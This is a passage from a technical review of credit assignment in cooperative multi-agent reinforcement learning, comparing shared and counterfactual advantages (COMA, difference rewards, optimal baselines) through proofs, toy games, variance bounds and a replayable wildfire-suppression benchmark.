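The "aristocrat utility" does away with the default. It subtracts the average team reward over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take them:

$$AU_i(\mathbf{a}) = G(\mathbf{a}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b)\, G(b, \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Wolpert and Tumer derived the counterfactual advantage, under some approximations, as the aligned difference payoff that is easiest to learn from. The average action used in the bar problem gives a substitute that takes less computation, because it evaluates $G$ once at the average action instead of averaging $G$ over the actions.

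*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) tested the aristocrat utility on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a combination. The goal is to choose devices whose errors cancel out. With 100 agents, the aristocrat utility gave the best results, while agents that received the team reward struggled to learn. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility beat a simple greedy search by a factor of about twenty.

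The average in the aristocrat utility depends on the agent's own probabilities. Once the agent starts learning from the new payoff, its behaviour changes and the payoff is no longer the aristocrat utility for that behaviour. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem, and they avoided it by using fixed, uniform probabilities. A policy gradient method can instead recompute the average from the current policy each time it collects data, and it treats the result as a constant when it takes the gradient.

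All of these payoffs also require the team reward for actions that no agent took. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset and rerun.

### COMA's advantage

Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA in 2018. It applies the same averaging to the joint action value $Q$, which a centralised critic learns:

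$$A_i^{\text{cf}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s,(b,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big).$$

COMA's counterfactual advantage is the $Q$-value of the joint action taken minus a baseline. The baseline averages $Q$ over one agent's possible actions, weighted by that agent's policy, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. Because $Q$ includes all future reward, the comparison covers the later consequences of the current action as well as the immediate reward. The critic can estimate values for actions that nobody took, so COMA needs neither the reward function nor extra simulation to compute the baseline. With ten agents and nine actions each, the baseline takes nine values per agent, although there are about 3.5 billion joint actions.

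In the idle-partner game, where agent 2's choice has no effect on the reward, the counterfactual advantage removes all the noise from agent 2's updates. If agent 1 works, agent 2's action has a value of 10, and so does its baseline, because the other action has the same value. If agent 1 idles, both are 0. Agent 2's advantage is therefore always zero, while agent 1's is still +5 for working and −5 for idling.

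### Why the expected gradient stays the same

Take any baseline $b(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$ that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s own action. Hold the state, the observations and the teammates' actions fixed, and average the baseline's contribution to the gradient over agent $i$'s possible actions:

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\; b\; \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \;=\; b \sum_{a_i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \;=\; b\, \nabla_{\theta_i} 1 \;=\; 0.$$

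The first step uses $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the second uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. The contribution is zero for every state and every combination of teammates' actions, so it is zero on average. Intuitively, a policy can make one action more likely only by making others less likely, so a bonus that is the same for every action doesn't push the policy in any direction on average.

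The proof assumes that the agents choose their actions independently given their observations. If a teammate saw $a_i$ before acting, its action could depend on $a_i$, and a baseline that used that action could bias the gradient. The proof also holds when agents share parameters, because the same calculation applies to each agent's term in the sum.

Neither $V(s)$ nor COMA's baseline depends on $a_i$. With exact values, it follows that

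$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A_i^{\text{cf}}(s,\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i\big].$$

The shared and counterfactual advantages thus give the same expected gradient and optimise the same objective. The choice between them affects only the variance of the gradient estimates.

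### Either suffices, or both needed

Two small games illustrate the difference. In both, two agents each work or idle with probability 1/2. In the "either suffices" game, the team gets a reward of 1 if at least one agent works, so $V = 0.75$. In the "both needed" game, it gets 1 only if both work, so $V = 0.25$. Each counterfactual cell below gives agent 1's advantage, then agent 2's.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Either suffices: shared | Either suffices: counterfactual | Both needed: shared | Both needed: counterfactual |
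|---|---|---|---|---|
| work, work | +0.25 | 0, 0 | +0.75 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| work, idle | +0.25 | +0.5, 0 | −0.25 | 0, −0.5 |
| idle, work | +0.25 | 0, +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5, 0 |
| idle, idle | −0.75 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents work when either would suffice. If one agent had idled, the reward would still have been 1, so each agent's baseline is 1 and its credit is 0. When both agents are needed and both work, either agent idling would have reduced the reward to 0. Each agent's baseline is then 0.5, and its credit is +0.5.

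A credit of 0 for working does not stop the agents from learning to work. In the "either suffices" game, they learn it from the rounds in which the partner idles. With the same log-odds weights as in the idle-partner game, the average update toward working is 0.125 in both games and with both signals, as the proof requires. The variance of the update is half as large with the counterfactual advantage.

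The counterfactual credits don't add up to the joint advantage. When both agents work, the credits sum to 0 in the first game, where the joint advantage is 0.25, and to 1 in the second, where it is 0.75. This doesn't harm learning, because each agent's gradient uses only its own credit, but it means the credits aren't shares of the team's success. In the fridge example, each of the three necessary carriers can be credited with the entire result.

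Kuba and colleagues prove that the agents' advantages do add up to the joint advantage if they are taken in sequence, with each agent's advantage conditional on the actions of the agents before it and averaged over the actions of the agents after it. The credit each agent gets then depends on the order. When both agents work in the "either suffices" game, the first agent in the sequence gets 0.25 and the second gets 0, and reversing the order reverses the credit, although both agents did the same thing.

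### Where the equality stops

The equality requires exact values, but COMA has to learn its critic. By the proof above, an error in the baseline is harmless, but an error in the value of the action taken can bias the update. Suppose that in the idle-partner game the critic overvalues going left by 1. When agent 1 works, the critic's estimates for agent 2 are 11 for left and 10 for right, with an average of 10.5. Agent 2 gets an advantage of +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, and both push it toward left. More samples don't help as long as the error remains. If the algorithm instead subtracts the same baseline from the actual return of 10, agent 2 gets −0.5 for either action, and the two updates cancel on average.

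Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, tested a change of this sort to COMA on three SMAC maps. They replaced the critic's value for the chosen action with rewards from the next few steps plus a discounted later estimate, and performance improved considerably. Errors in the learned $V$ also bias the shared advantage when it is estimated by GAE with $\lambda$ below 1. With learned critics, the two signals usually have different biases, and which bias is worse depends on the accuracy of the networks.

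PPO's clipping breaks the equality even when every value is exact. Whether clipping stops an update depends on the sign of the advantage, and the two signals don't always have the same sign. In the "either suffices" game, suppose earlier passes over the batch have raised agent 1's probability of working from 0.5 to 0.65. The importance ratio is then 1.3 for working and 0.7 for idling. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops any further update that would make working more likely.

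With the counterfactual advantage, every non-zero credit for agent 1 favours working, so clipping removes all of these updates and the policy stays where it is. With the shared advantage, agent 1 received +0.25 for idling in the rounds where it idled and agent 2 worked. Clipping keeps this update because it moves the ratio back toward 1, but removes the other three cases, which used to outweigh it, so the agent drifts back toward idling. Without clipping, both advantages would continue to push the policy toward working with equal strength. The effect in this example is small and only pulls the policy back toward the one that collected the data, but it shows why a proof about averages doesn't carry over to an objective that discards some of the samples.

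Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a new batch, but Li and colleagues made 5 to 15 passes over each batch on SMAC, so the large majority of their updates came after that step.

Normalisation also affects the two signals differently. Subtracting the batch mean barely changes the expected gradient, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update. In the idle-partner game, the shared advantages have a standard deviation of 5 and normalise to ±1. The two agents' counterfactual advantages, pooled together, have a standard deviation of about 3.5 because half of them are zero, so agent 1's advantages become ±1.4 and its updates are 40% larger relative to the entropy bonus. Normalising each agent's advantages separately would be worse. Agent 2's advantages should be zero, but a learned critic would leave small errors, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation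 would scale them up to the size of agent 1's real signal.

Such details can account for an entire result. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) re-examined several single-agent methods whose baselines depend on the agent's own action. These baselines need a correction term to keep the gradient unbiased. The code for one method, Q-Prop, normalised the main term but not the correction, which biased the gradient. When Tucker and colleagues normalised both terms, Q-Prop did no better than TRPO, the algorithm it was meant to improve on. The biased version had outperformed both TRPO and the corrected version on two simulated robots. COMA's baseline needs no correction term, so this mistake can't occur there, but a comparison of advantage estimators should still normalise them in the same way.

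When data is reused, the counterfactual baseline's expected contribution to the gradient remains zero until clipping sets in. The baseline is out of date on later passes because it uses the old policy's probabilities, but it still doesn't depend on the agent's own action, and the importance ratio corrects for the change in the agent's policy. The agent's own ratio doesn't correct for changes in its teammates' policies, but this affects the shared and agent-specific advantages in the same way.

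Fitting the baseline to a batch and then using it to compute advantages on the same batch does cause bias, because the baseline then contains information about the returns that followed the agent's own actions. Tucker and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful network could fit the batch perfectly and reduce the learning signal to zero. MAPPO avoids this by computing the advantages before it updates the critic.

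### Changing the baseline and changing the reward

Difference rewards and counterfactual advantages give the same expected gradient in a one-step game. Over several steps they can lead to different behaviour, because the counterfactual baseline affects only the update for the current action, whereas a difference reward also changes the value of the states and actions that lead up to it.

Suppose an agent first chooses between opening a gate for a teammate and walking to a workbench. Neither action earns an immediate reward. If the agent opens the gate, the teammate collects a reward of 10 for the team at the next step, whatever the agent does then. At the workbench, the agent can earn the team a reward of 1 by working. Opening the gate is therefore better for the team.

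Suppose the agent instead receives a difference reward at each step, with idling as the default action. After it opens the gate, its second-step reward is $10 - 10 = 0$, because the teammate would have collected the 10 anyway. At the workbench, its reward is $1 - 0 = 1$. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards therefore goes to the workbench, and the team earns 1 instead of 10. The counterfactual advantage avoids this problem. If the agent always works once it is at the workbench, the exact values of its first choice are 10 for the gate and 1 for the workbench. If it chooses between them with equal probability, the baseline is 5.5, and the advantages are +4.5 for the gate and −4.5 for the workbench.

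The amount subtracted at the second step depends on the state the team has reached, which the agent's first action determined, so it isn't a valid baseline for that action. Li and colleagues show that subtracting the discounted sum of such terms generally shifts the gradient, although Castellini and colleagues treat that sum as a valid baseline. The wonderful life utility in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* avoids this problem by resetting everything the agent's action affected, including at later times. In the gate example, that would include the teammate's 10, so the agent would get full credit for opening the gate. But the designer then has to know which later events depended on the action, and can't learn this from the reward function alone.

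## How team size affects gradient noise

With exact values, the shared and counterfactual advantages give the same expected gradient, so team size can affect the choice between them only through gradient noise. A simple game shows how large this effect can be.

### A sum of independent choices

Each of $n$ agents chooses +1 or −1, and the team reward is the sum of the choices. Every agent has a logistic policy with a single weight, its log-odds of choosing +1, and starts at even odds. The expected reward $V$ is then 0, and the gradient of the log-probability of agent $i$'s choice is $a_i/2$. With the shared advantage, one gradient sample for agent $i$ is

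$$\frac{a_i}{2}\sum_{j} a_j = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_i}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} a_j.$$

The ½ is the true gradient, and the rest is noise with mean 0 and variance $(n-1)/4$. Each teammate adds ¼ to the variance. The counterfactual advantage subtracts the teammates' choices and leaves only $a_i$, so every sample is exactly ½ and the variance is 0.

An agent using the shared advantage has to average over $100(n-1)$ rounds to reduce the standard error to 10% of the gradient, which means 100 rounds for two agents and 1,500 for sixteen.

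The result changes if all the agents share one weight. The gradient sample is then the sum of the agents' terms, which is half the square of the total. Its mean is $n/2$ and its variance is $n(n-1)/2$, so the standard deviation relative to the mean is $\sqrt{2(n-1)/n}$. This ratio is 1 for two agents and stays below $\sqrt{2}$ for any team size. It stays bounded because the agents' gradients all point the same way, so the mean grows as fast as the standard deviation.

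| Agents | Rounds needed, separate weights | Rounds needed, one shared weight | Rounds needed, counterfactual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 300 | 150 | 1 |
| 16 | 1,500 | 188 | 1 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 198 | 1 |

This suggests that team size alone is a weak reason to use agent-specific advantages in a homogeneous team, where all the agents should learn the same behaviour and share parameters. The counterfactual advantage still saves a lot of data in this game, but adding agents beyond the first few hardly increases the saving.

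Many teams fall between the two cases. If groups of $m$ agents each share a weight, the variance relative to the squared mean is $1 + (n-2)/m$. Sixteen agents in four roles of four would need 450 rounds. The relative variance therefore depends mostly on the size of the team relative to the number of agents learning the same thing. A single network that takes the agent's role or identity as an input can behave like several separate ones, so parameter sharing doesn't guarantee a lower relative variance.

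### Bounds that grow with the team

Kuba and colleagues extend this reasoning to any cooperative task. They start from the fact that the agents' advantages add up to the joint advantage when taken in sequence, which they call the advantage decomposition lemma. Write $Q(s,a_{1:k})$ for the expected return when the first $k$ agents take the given actions and the others follow their policies. With no actions fixed this is $V(s)$, and with all of them fixed it is $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$. Then

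$$A(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,Q(s,a_{1:i}) - Q(s,a_{1:i-1})\,\big],$$

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The lemma holds for any reward function and any order of the agents, and methods that update agents one after another build on it.

Each bracket averages to zero whatever the earlier agents did, so the brackets are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the joint advantage. In the "either suffices" game, where one working agent out of two is enough, the first agent's bracket has a variance of 0.0625 and the second's has an average variance of 0.125. These add up to 0.1875, the variance of the shared advantage. Kuba and colleagues also prove that the variance of the joint advantage is at most the sum of the variances of the agents' counterfactual advantages, which is 0.25 in this game.

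They then compare gradient estimators for agent $i$. One uses the joint value $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$. The other uses $Q_i(s,a_i)$, which is the joint value averaged over everything the teammates might do. Both have the same mean, and at a given time step their variances differ by exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\|\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i \mid s)\|^2\,\big(Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q_i(s,a_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

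This excess is the noise from the teammates' actions. Let $B_i$ be the largest possible length of agent $i$'s log-probability gradient, $\epsilon_j$ the largest absolute counterfactual advantage of agent $j$, and $\epsilon$ the largest of all the $\epsilon_j$. The excess is then at most

$$B_i^2\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (n-1)\,B_i^2\epsilon^2.$$

If agent $i$ uses COMA's counterfactual advantage instead of the joint value, the bound is $B_i^2\epsilon_i^2$, which doesn't contain $n$. For a whole episode, both bounds are divided by $1-\gamma^2$. That factor comes from summing the variances of the time steps as if the steps were independent. Successive steps of an episode generally aren't independent, so the bounds are more reliable for a single step.

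The theorem's bound also holds for the exact shared advantage, although the theorem uses raw values and MAPPO subtracts $V(s)$. If both estimators subtract $V(s)$, their means stay the same and the difference inside the square is still $(Q - V) - (Q_i - V) = Q - Q_i$, so the excess doesn't change. The bound is tight in the sum-of-choices game, where $B_i = 1/2$ and $\epsilon = 1$ give $(n-1)/4$.

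All of this assumes exact critics. Kuba and colleagues call the estimator with $Q_i$ "decentralised", but it differs from the one IPPO uses. IPPO computes its advantages from sampled team rewards, so they still contain noise from teammates even though its critic takes only one agent's observations as input.

### The minimum-variance baseline

COMA's baseline removes noise from teammates, but it isn't the best possible baseline. Fix the state and the teammates' actions, and let $w(a_i)$ be the squared length of agent $i$'s log-probability gradient. The baseline $b$ doesn't affect the mean, so minimising the variance means minimising

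$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[(Q - b)^2\, w\big] = b^2\,\mathbb{E}[w] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}[Qw] + \mathbb{E}[Q^2 w].$$

This is a quadratic in $b$ with its minimum at

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}[\,Q\,w\,]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}[\,w\,]}.$$

COMA's baseline is an average of $Q$ weighted only by the action probabilities. The optimal baseline also weights each action by $w$, which is large for rare actions because they move the policy further when they occur. Any other baseline $b$ adds $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}[w]$ to the variance. Computing $w$ for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so Kuba and colleagues compute it from the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, which for discrete actions requires only the action probabilities.

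Their numerical example has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, which gives advantages of −9.7, −10.7 and 88.3. The optimal baseline weights the actions by about 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43, which gives a baseline of 43.7 and signals of −41.7, −42.7 and 56.3. The variance is 1,321 without a baseline, 1,015 with COMA's (which should be about 1,020 after correcting an arithmetic slip) and 673 with the optimal one. The optimal baseline cuts COMA's variance by about a third. The teammates' actions are fixed throughout, so the reduction is entirely in the noise from the agent's own exploration and doesn't depend on team size.

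COMA's choice of weights can even make the counterfactual advantage noisier than the shared advantage. This happens in the "either suffices" game when agent 1 works only 10% of the time and agent 2 still works half the time. Agent 1's average update toward working is 0.045. In the 5% of rounds where agent 1 works and agent 2 idles, the counterfactual advantage is 0.9 and the update is 0.81. The shared baseline of 0.55 is closer to the optimal baseline in those rounds, and using it halves the update. Even with exact values, the variance of agent 1's update is 0.031 with the counterfactual advantage, 0.017 with the shared advantage and 0.002 with the optimal baseline.

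### How large is the noise in practice?

Kuba and colleagues' upper bounds on the noise use the largest advantage and the largest gradient anywhere in the task. Typical values may be far smaller, so the bounds don't show that the noise is large in practice. Teammates that rarely explore or whose actions hardly matter add little noise, which is why some methods drop irrelevant teammates from an agent's learning signal.

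Even when a noise bound does not depend on $n$, the amount of data needed can grow with $n$ because the gradient itself can shrink. Suppose the team gets a reward of 1 only if all $n$ agents work, and each works with probability ½. An agent's counterfactual advantage is then nonzero only when all its teammates work. With sixteen agents, getting the standard error down to 10% of the gradient takes about 3.3 million rounds with the counterfactual advantage and 6.6 million with the shared one. The counterfactual advantage halves the variance at every team size, but the number of rounds needed still grows exponentially with $n$ for both.

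Kuba and colleagues tested their baseline in a modified multi-agent PPO with a learned $Q$ critic and no GAE. They compared it with a $V(s)$ baseline on four SMAC maps and four Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds each. The win rate rose from zero to 90% on one SMAC map, and performance improved on most of the MuJoCo tasks. The standard deviation of the gradient norm fell by two thirds on a SMAC map with three agents, but by only 3% to 9% on the MuJoCo tasks.

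They argue that the benefit grows with the number of agents. Their figures offer little support for this, since the reduction they report is 40% on the map with 27 agents, which is smaller than on the map with three. Gradient length is also an indirect measure of noise, because it depends on the policy too, and the two versions learn different policies.

Attributing the gains to less noise from teammates has a further problem. In the published pseudocode, the critic's inputs are the state, the agent's index and that agent's own action. Without the teammates' actions as input, the critic can only learn their average effect, so it would remove most of the teammates' noise whichever baseline is used. If the code matches the pseudocode, the experiment mainly tests how well the baseline handles each agent's own exploration. The experiment also provides little evidence about standard MAPPO, which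 has no $Q$ critic and relies on GAE.

### Measured growth and guidance from a model

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured gradient noise in a one-step congestion game with $N$ agents and $N$ resources. Each agent picks the resource that will carry its single unit of demand. The team reward is $-\sum_k x_k^2/c_k$, where $x_k$ is the load on resource $k$ and $c_k$ is its capacity. They calculated the true gradient exactly, sampled 4,000 joint actions from fixed random policies, and measured how far each gradient sample was from the true gradient. With the exact expected reward as the baseline, the variance per agent rose from 8.9 for 5 agents to about 5,700 for 1,500.

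This is good evidence that the growth is real rather than an artifact of a loose bound. The variance grew somewhat faster than linearly, rising about 640-fold as the team grew 300-fold. But the number of actions also grew with the team, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of extra teammates.

Yang and Liu's remedy is to add knowledge from an analytical model. In many engineering systems, such a model can calculate an efficient state $\tilde{x}$, for example server loads in proportion to server capacities. Their method, descent-guided policy gradient, replaces agent $i$'s advantage with

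$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}_t - \alpha\,\big\langle x_{t+1} - \tilde{x}_{t+1},\; z_i\big\rangle,$$

where $z_i$ describes how agent $i$'s action changes the system state and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the guidance. An agent that sends a job to an overloaded server gets a negative signal, whatever happened on the other servers. In the congestion game, the variance of the guidance part levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onward.

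Unlike a baseline, the guidance changes the expected gradient. Yang and Liu prove that it leaves the stationary points unchanged, but their proof assumes that moving the system toward $\tilde{x}$ always improves the team's return and that the policies meet some conditions. For their cloud-scheduling task, they prove that moving toward $\tilde{x}$ reduces a measure of load imbalance, then assume that the return improves too.

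The variance stays constant only if $\alpha$ approaches 1 as the team grows, so the actual reward has less and less influence. At a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.9, the value used for large teams, the reward part keeps 1% of its variance. Based on the congestion-game figures for 1,500 agents, that is about 57, compared with less than 2 from the guidance.

In cloud scheduling, $N$ agents place jobs on $N$ servers. The guided method, MAPPO and IPPO performed about equally with two agents. With ten, the guided method scored −9.7, MAPPO −29.4 and IPPO −28.7, although MAPPO and IPPO trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. With 1,500 agents, MAPPO and IPPO did not converge, while the guided method slightly beat a centralised heuristic that assigns each job to the fullest server with room for it. MAPPO's decline fits the noise explanation, but the guided method also used information about good server loads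 that MAPPO did not. A fair test would need a method with equally low noise and no such information.

Yang and Liu don't test the counterfactual advantage, though it is an obvious candidate. They list its variance as growing with $N$ because they hold that COMA reduces only the noise from the agent's own action. For exact critics, both Kuba and colleagues' theorem and the congestion game contradict this. With the teammates' choices fixed, an agent that joins resource $k$ changes the reward by $-(2y_k+1)/c_k$, where $y_k$ is the number of other units already there. The counterfactual advantage therefore depends only on the loads at the resources the agent might choose. These loads don't grow with the team, so its variance would level off, as the guidance's variance does. It is unclear whether a learned critic for 1,500 agents could come close to this.

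### How far the single-agent evidence carries over

In single-agent learning, baselines that use more than the state have a poor record. Tucker and colleagues found implementation errors in several of these methods and measured how much such a baseline could help. They split the gradient's variance into parts due to the states the agent visits, the action it samples in each state, and everything that happens afterwards. A baseline can reduce only the part due to the sampled action.

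On a simulated humanoid robot with full returns, later events caused far more variance than the action noise left by a state-dependent baseline, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have reduced the variance by almost nothing. GAE reduces the noise from later events, so a perfect baseline would have helped there. But learned action-dependent baselines gave about the same variance as learned state-dependent ones, and both were far worse than exact baselines. A more accurate value function would have reduced the variance more than switching to a perfect action-dependent baseline. Tucker and colleagues expect exceptions where a single action can greatly change the return, such as stepping off a cliff.

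The result doesn't transfer directly to teams. With a single agent, $V(s)$ already removes most of the action noise. In a team, $V(s)$ leaves in the noise from all the teammates' current actions. This noise can grow with the number of agents $n$, and a counterfactual baseline can remove it.

However, the noise from later events also grows with team size. Suppose the agents play the sum-of-choices game repeatedly in one long episode, and each uses GAE with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The teammates' current choices contribute $(n-1)/4$ to the variance of a gradient sample, and everyone's later choices contribute about $7.7n/4$. For sixteen agents, subtracting a counterfactual baseline from the GAE estimate would remove only about 11% of the variance, compared with all of it in the one-step game. COMA avoids the later noise by using the critic's $Q$ in place of sampled rewards, but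 errors in the critic can bias the gradient.

Tucker and colleagues' finding about learned baselines is therefore the more worrying one for teams. A counterfactual baseline needs a critic that can separate the effects of many agents' actions, and such a critic is usually harder to learn than $V(s)$.

### Critics that see more of the team

A less demanding option is to keep a single shared advantage and give the critic more information. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this for teams in which the learning agents play alongside unfamiliar teammates that the algorithm doesn't control. It compared a critic that receives only the learners' histories with one that also receives the unfamiliar teammates' histories. Neither critic receives those teammates' current actions, so this isn't a counterfactual baseline.

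In one example, two learners and four other agents each output 0 or 1, and the team gets a reward of 1 if all six outputs match. At the start of each episode, the four others are either a group that mostly outputs 0 or one that mostly outputs 1. The learners both output 0 with probability 0.8 and both output 1 otherwise. When the learners output 0, the variance of the advantage is 0.221 if the critic can't distinguish the two groups and 0.124 if it can.

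If both critics are exact and the estimate of $Q$ is the same, the better-informed baseline reduces the variance for an action only when the correlation between $Q$ and $V$ exceeds $\sigma_V/(2\sigma_Q)$, where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of $Q$ and $V$ across the teammates' possible histories. If the learners in the example output 0 with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, the better-informed critic raises the variance for that choice from 0.22 to about 0.26.

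McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the variance still falls on average over the learners' actions. This can be proved under the same conditions. For one action, the variance falls by $2\,\text{Cov}(Q,V) - \text{Var}(V)$. Since $Q$ averages to $V$ over the learners' actions, the average reduction is $\text{Var}(V)$, which is never negative. But this result is about the variance of the advantage, not of the gradient, which gives extra weight to rare actions. A baseline can therefore make the advantages less noisy but the gradient noisier, as the "either suffices" game showed.

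McAlinden and colleagues cite an earlier result that seems to conflict with this one. Lyu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a centralised critic on the joint history gives the same expected gradient as a decentralised one, but with higher variance. The two results are compatible because the critic's output is used differently in each. When its output multiplies the gradient, as in Kuba and colleagues' theorem, seeing more of the team adds noise that a less informed critic would average out. When its output is the baseline for a sampled return, the return already contains that noise, and a better-informed critic can cancel some of it.

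In the experiments, the better-informed critic did at least as well as the other in every combination of task and algorithm. In a hunting game where agents must cooperate to catch large prey, it significantly improved one of the two algorithms with three of four types of unfamiliar teammate. In a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, it significantly improved one algorithm with all five types, while the other showed no significant difference. These gains came without agent-specific credit, so a comparison between shared and counterfactual advantages should give both critics the same information about the team.

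## Exact and learned credit compared

With exact values, the counterfactual advantage removes most of the noise that teammates add. COMA has to learn those values, and it has fallen out of use because newer methods tend to outperform it, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Either comparing an agent's action with the alternatives helps less than the theory suggests, or the learned comparisons are too inaccurate. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a task where the exact comparison is available for training agents and checking critics. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces one, a wildfire simulator called FLARE.

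### A fire that can be replayed

In the main task, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft have at most 100 steps to fight one fire at a random location on a 64 × 64 grid. At each step, every agent picks one of 20 actions, which combine five movements (including staying put) with four suppression options (including none). Ground crews can wet a cell for one step, halve its fuel, or clear it as part of a fireline, which must start at the map edge or at another fireline. Aircraft can wet up to nine cells at once, but they need water and can't drop it right next to a ground crew. The team reward is minus the burning added in that step, averaged over the map. The burn score is the total burning at the end, averaged the same way, so lower is better.

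The fire spreads at random, which makes it hard to see what one agent's action changed. FLARE can save the simulation's full state, including that of its random number generator, and run it again with one action changed, so that both runs use the same random draws. Moghaddasi tested how much this matters on 32 saved states. When the two runs used independent random draws, the variance of the measured difference was 934 times larger, and in 47% of the samples suppression appeared to increase the fire, which is impossible under the simulator's rules.

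### Training with four signals

Moghaddasi trained MAPPO with three different rewards:

- The shared reward is the ordinary team reward.
- The exact difference reward is the team reward minus the reward the same step would have had without the agent's suppression, under the same random draw.
- The local reward counts the cells an agent treats on or next to the fire, whether or not the treatment saves anything.

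If the fire adds 40 units of burning with an aircraft's drop and 43 without it, the aircraft's difference reward is 3 divided by 4,096, the number of cells. If two crews wet the same cell, each gets zero because removing either one alone changes nothing. A move earns no reward by itself, but GAE adds up later rewards, so a move toward the fire still gets credit for the suppression that follows.

A fourth version replaces MAPPO's usual advantage with a counterfactual advantage from a COMA-style critic. The critic takes as input the state of the fire, the teammates' actions, the agent's identity, and details such as positions and water levels. The table gives the average of the middle four of eight training runs, each tested on the same 30 new fires.

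| Training signal | Burn score (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6 | 26.1 to 26.9 |
| Local reward | 24.7 | 24.0 to 25.8 |
| Exact difference reward | 20.9 | 19.1 to 22.8 |
| Learned credit | 27.0 | 26.6 to 27.4 |

The exact difference reward beat every other signal in all eight pairs of runs with matching seeds. The local reward improved on the shared reward by about a third as much, so part of the benefit comes simply from rewarding agents for working near the fire. Learned credit did slightly worse than the shared reward in seven of the eight pairs.

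Two rules could have given the difference reward an unusual advantage: ground crews had unlimited water, and firelines could not start from burned ground. Moghaddasi changed each rule and retrained, and the difference reward still beat the shared reward in every pair. With both changes, the scores were 11.3% for the difference reward, 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared reward. A rerun under the original rules gave the difference reward 19.3% instead of 20.9%, so differences of a point or two between batches of runs mean little.

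The shared-reward baseline may be weaker than a well-tuned MAPPO. It trained on mini-batches, which Yu and colleagues found harmful on SMAC, and its critic received the same input for every agent, a setup that did badly on the harder SMAC maps. The difference reward used the same settings, but they probably hurt it less because its signal is less noisy.

In four of the eight learned-credit runs, the policy stopped changing because of a limit in the code. The code restricts the scores from which it computes action probabilities to between −10 and 10, and the gradient vanishes when every score falls outside that range. Two of these four runs ended with the same fixed action. But the other four runs did no better than the shared reward either. Removing the limit gave 27.3%. Also training the critic on replayed one-step outcomes of actions the agents hadn't taken gave 26.9%, still worse than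 the shared reward in all eight pairs.

### Auditing the critics

Moghaddasi then checked the critics from the four runs that had not frozen. For eight saved moments per critic, the simulator tried each of an agent's 20 possible actions 16 times, running to the end of the episode each time. It kept the teammates' current actions fixed and used the same random draws for all 20 actions. The average returns directly measure each action's counterfactual advantage.

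The critics predicted the team's return well, explaining 91% to 95% of its variation (an R² between 0.91 and 0.95). But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times larger than the measured credit. With 64 replays per action, the ratio was between 20 and 42 at moments earlier in the episode. More replays raise the ratio because they reduce the noise that inflates the measured credit. If $A$ is the true credit and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one replay's estimate, the average of $M$ replays has an expected square of $A^2 + \sigma^2/M$, so even the ratios from 64 replays are probably too low.

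If the credit were wrong only in size, it would do little harm, because MAPPO normalises the advantages in each batch. Two other findings suggest more serious errors.

In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases (eight agents at eight moments), the agent's choice made no difference to the return in any replay, but the critic still rated some actions higher than others, an error that no rescaling can fix. Most of these cases came late in the episode, with only 3 to 8 at earlier moments.

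The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between agents. This can hardly be right, because the agents start in a ring around the fire and the useful direction to move depends on where each one stands. Untrained critics of the same design had correlations just as high, so training did nothing to make the rankings specific to each agent. In a small trial, Moghaddasi gave each agent type its own output layer and trained on replayed outcomes, which lowered the correlation to between 0.14 and 0.30. The burn score was no better than with the shared reward, but two of the three policies froze, so the trial provides little evidence about whether better rankings would help.

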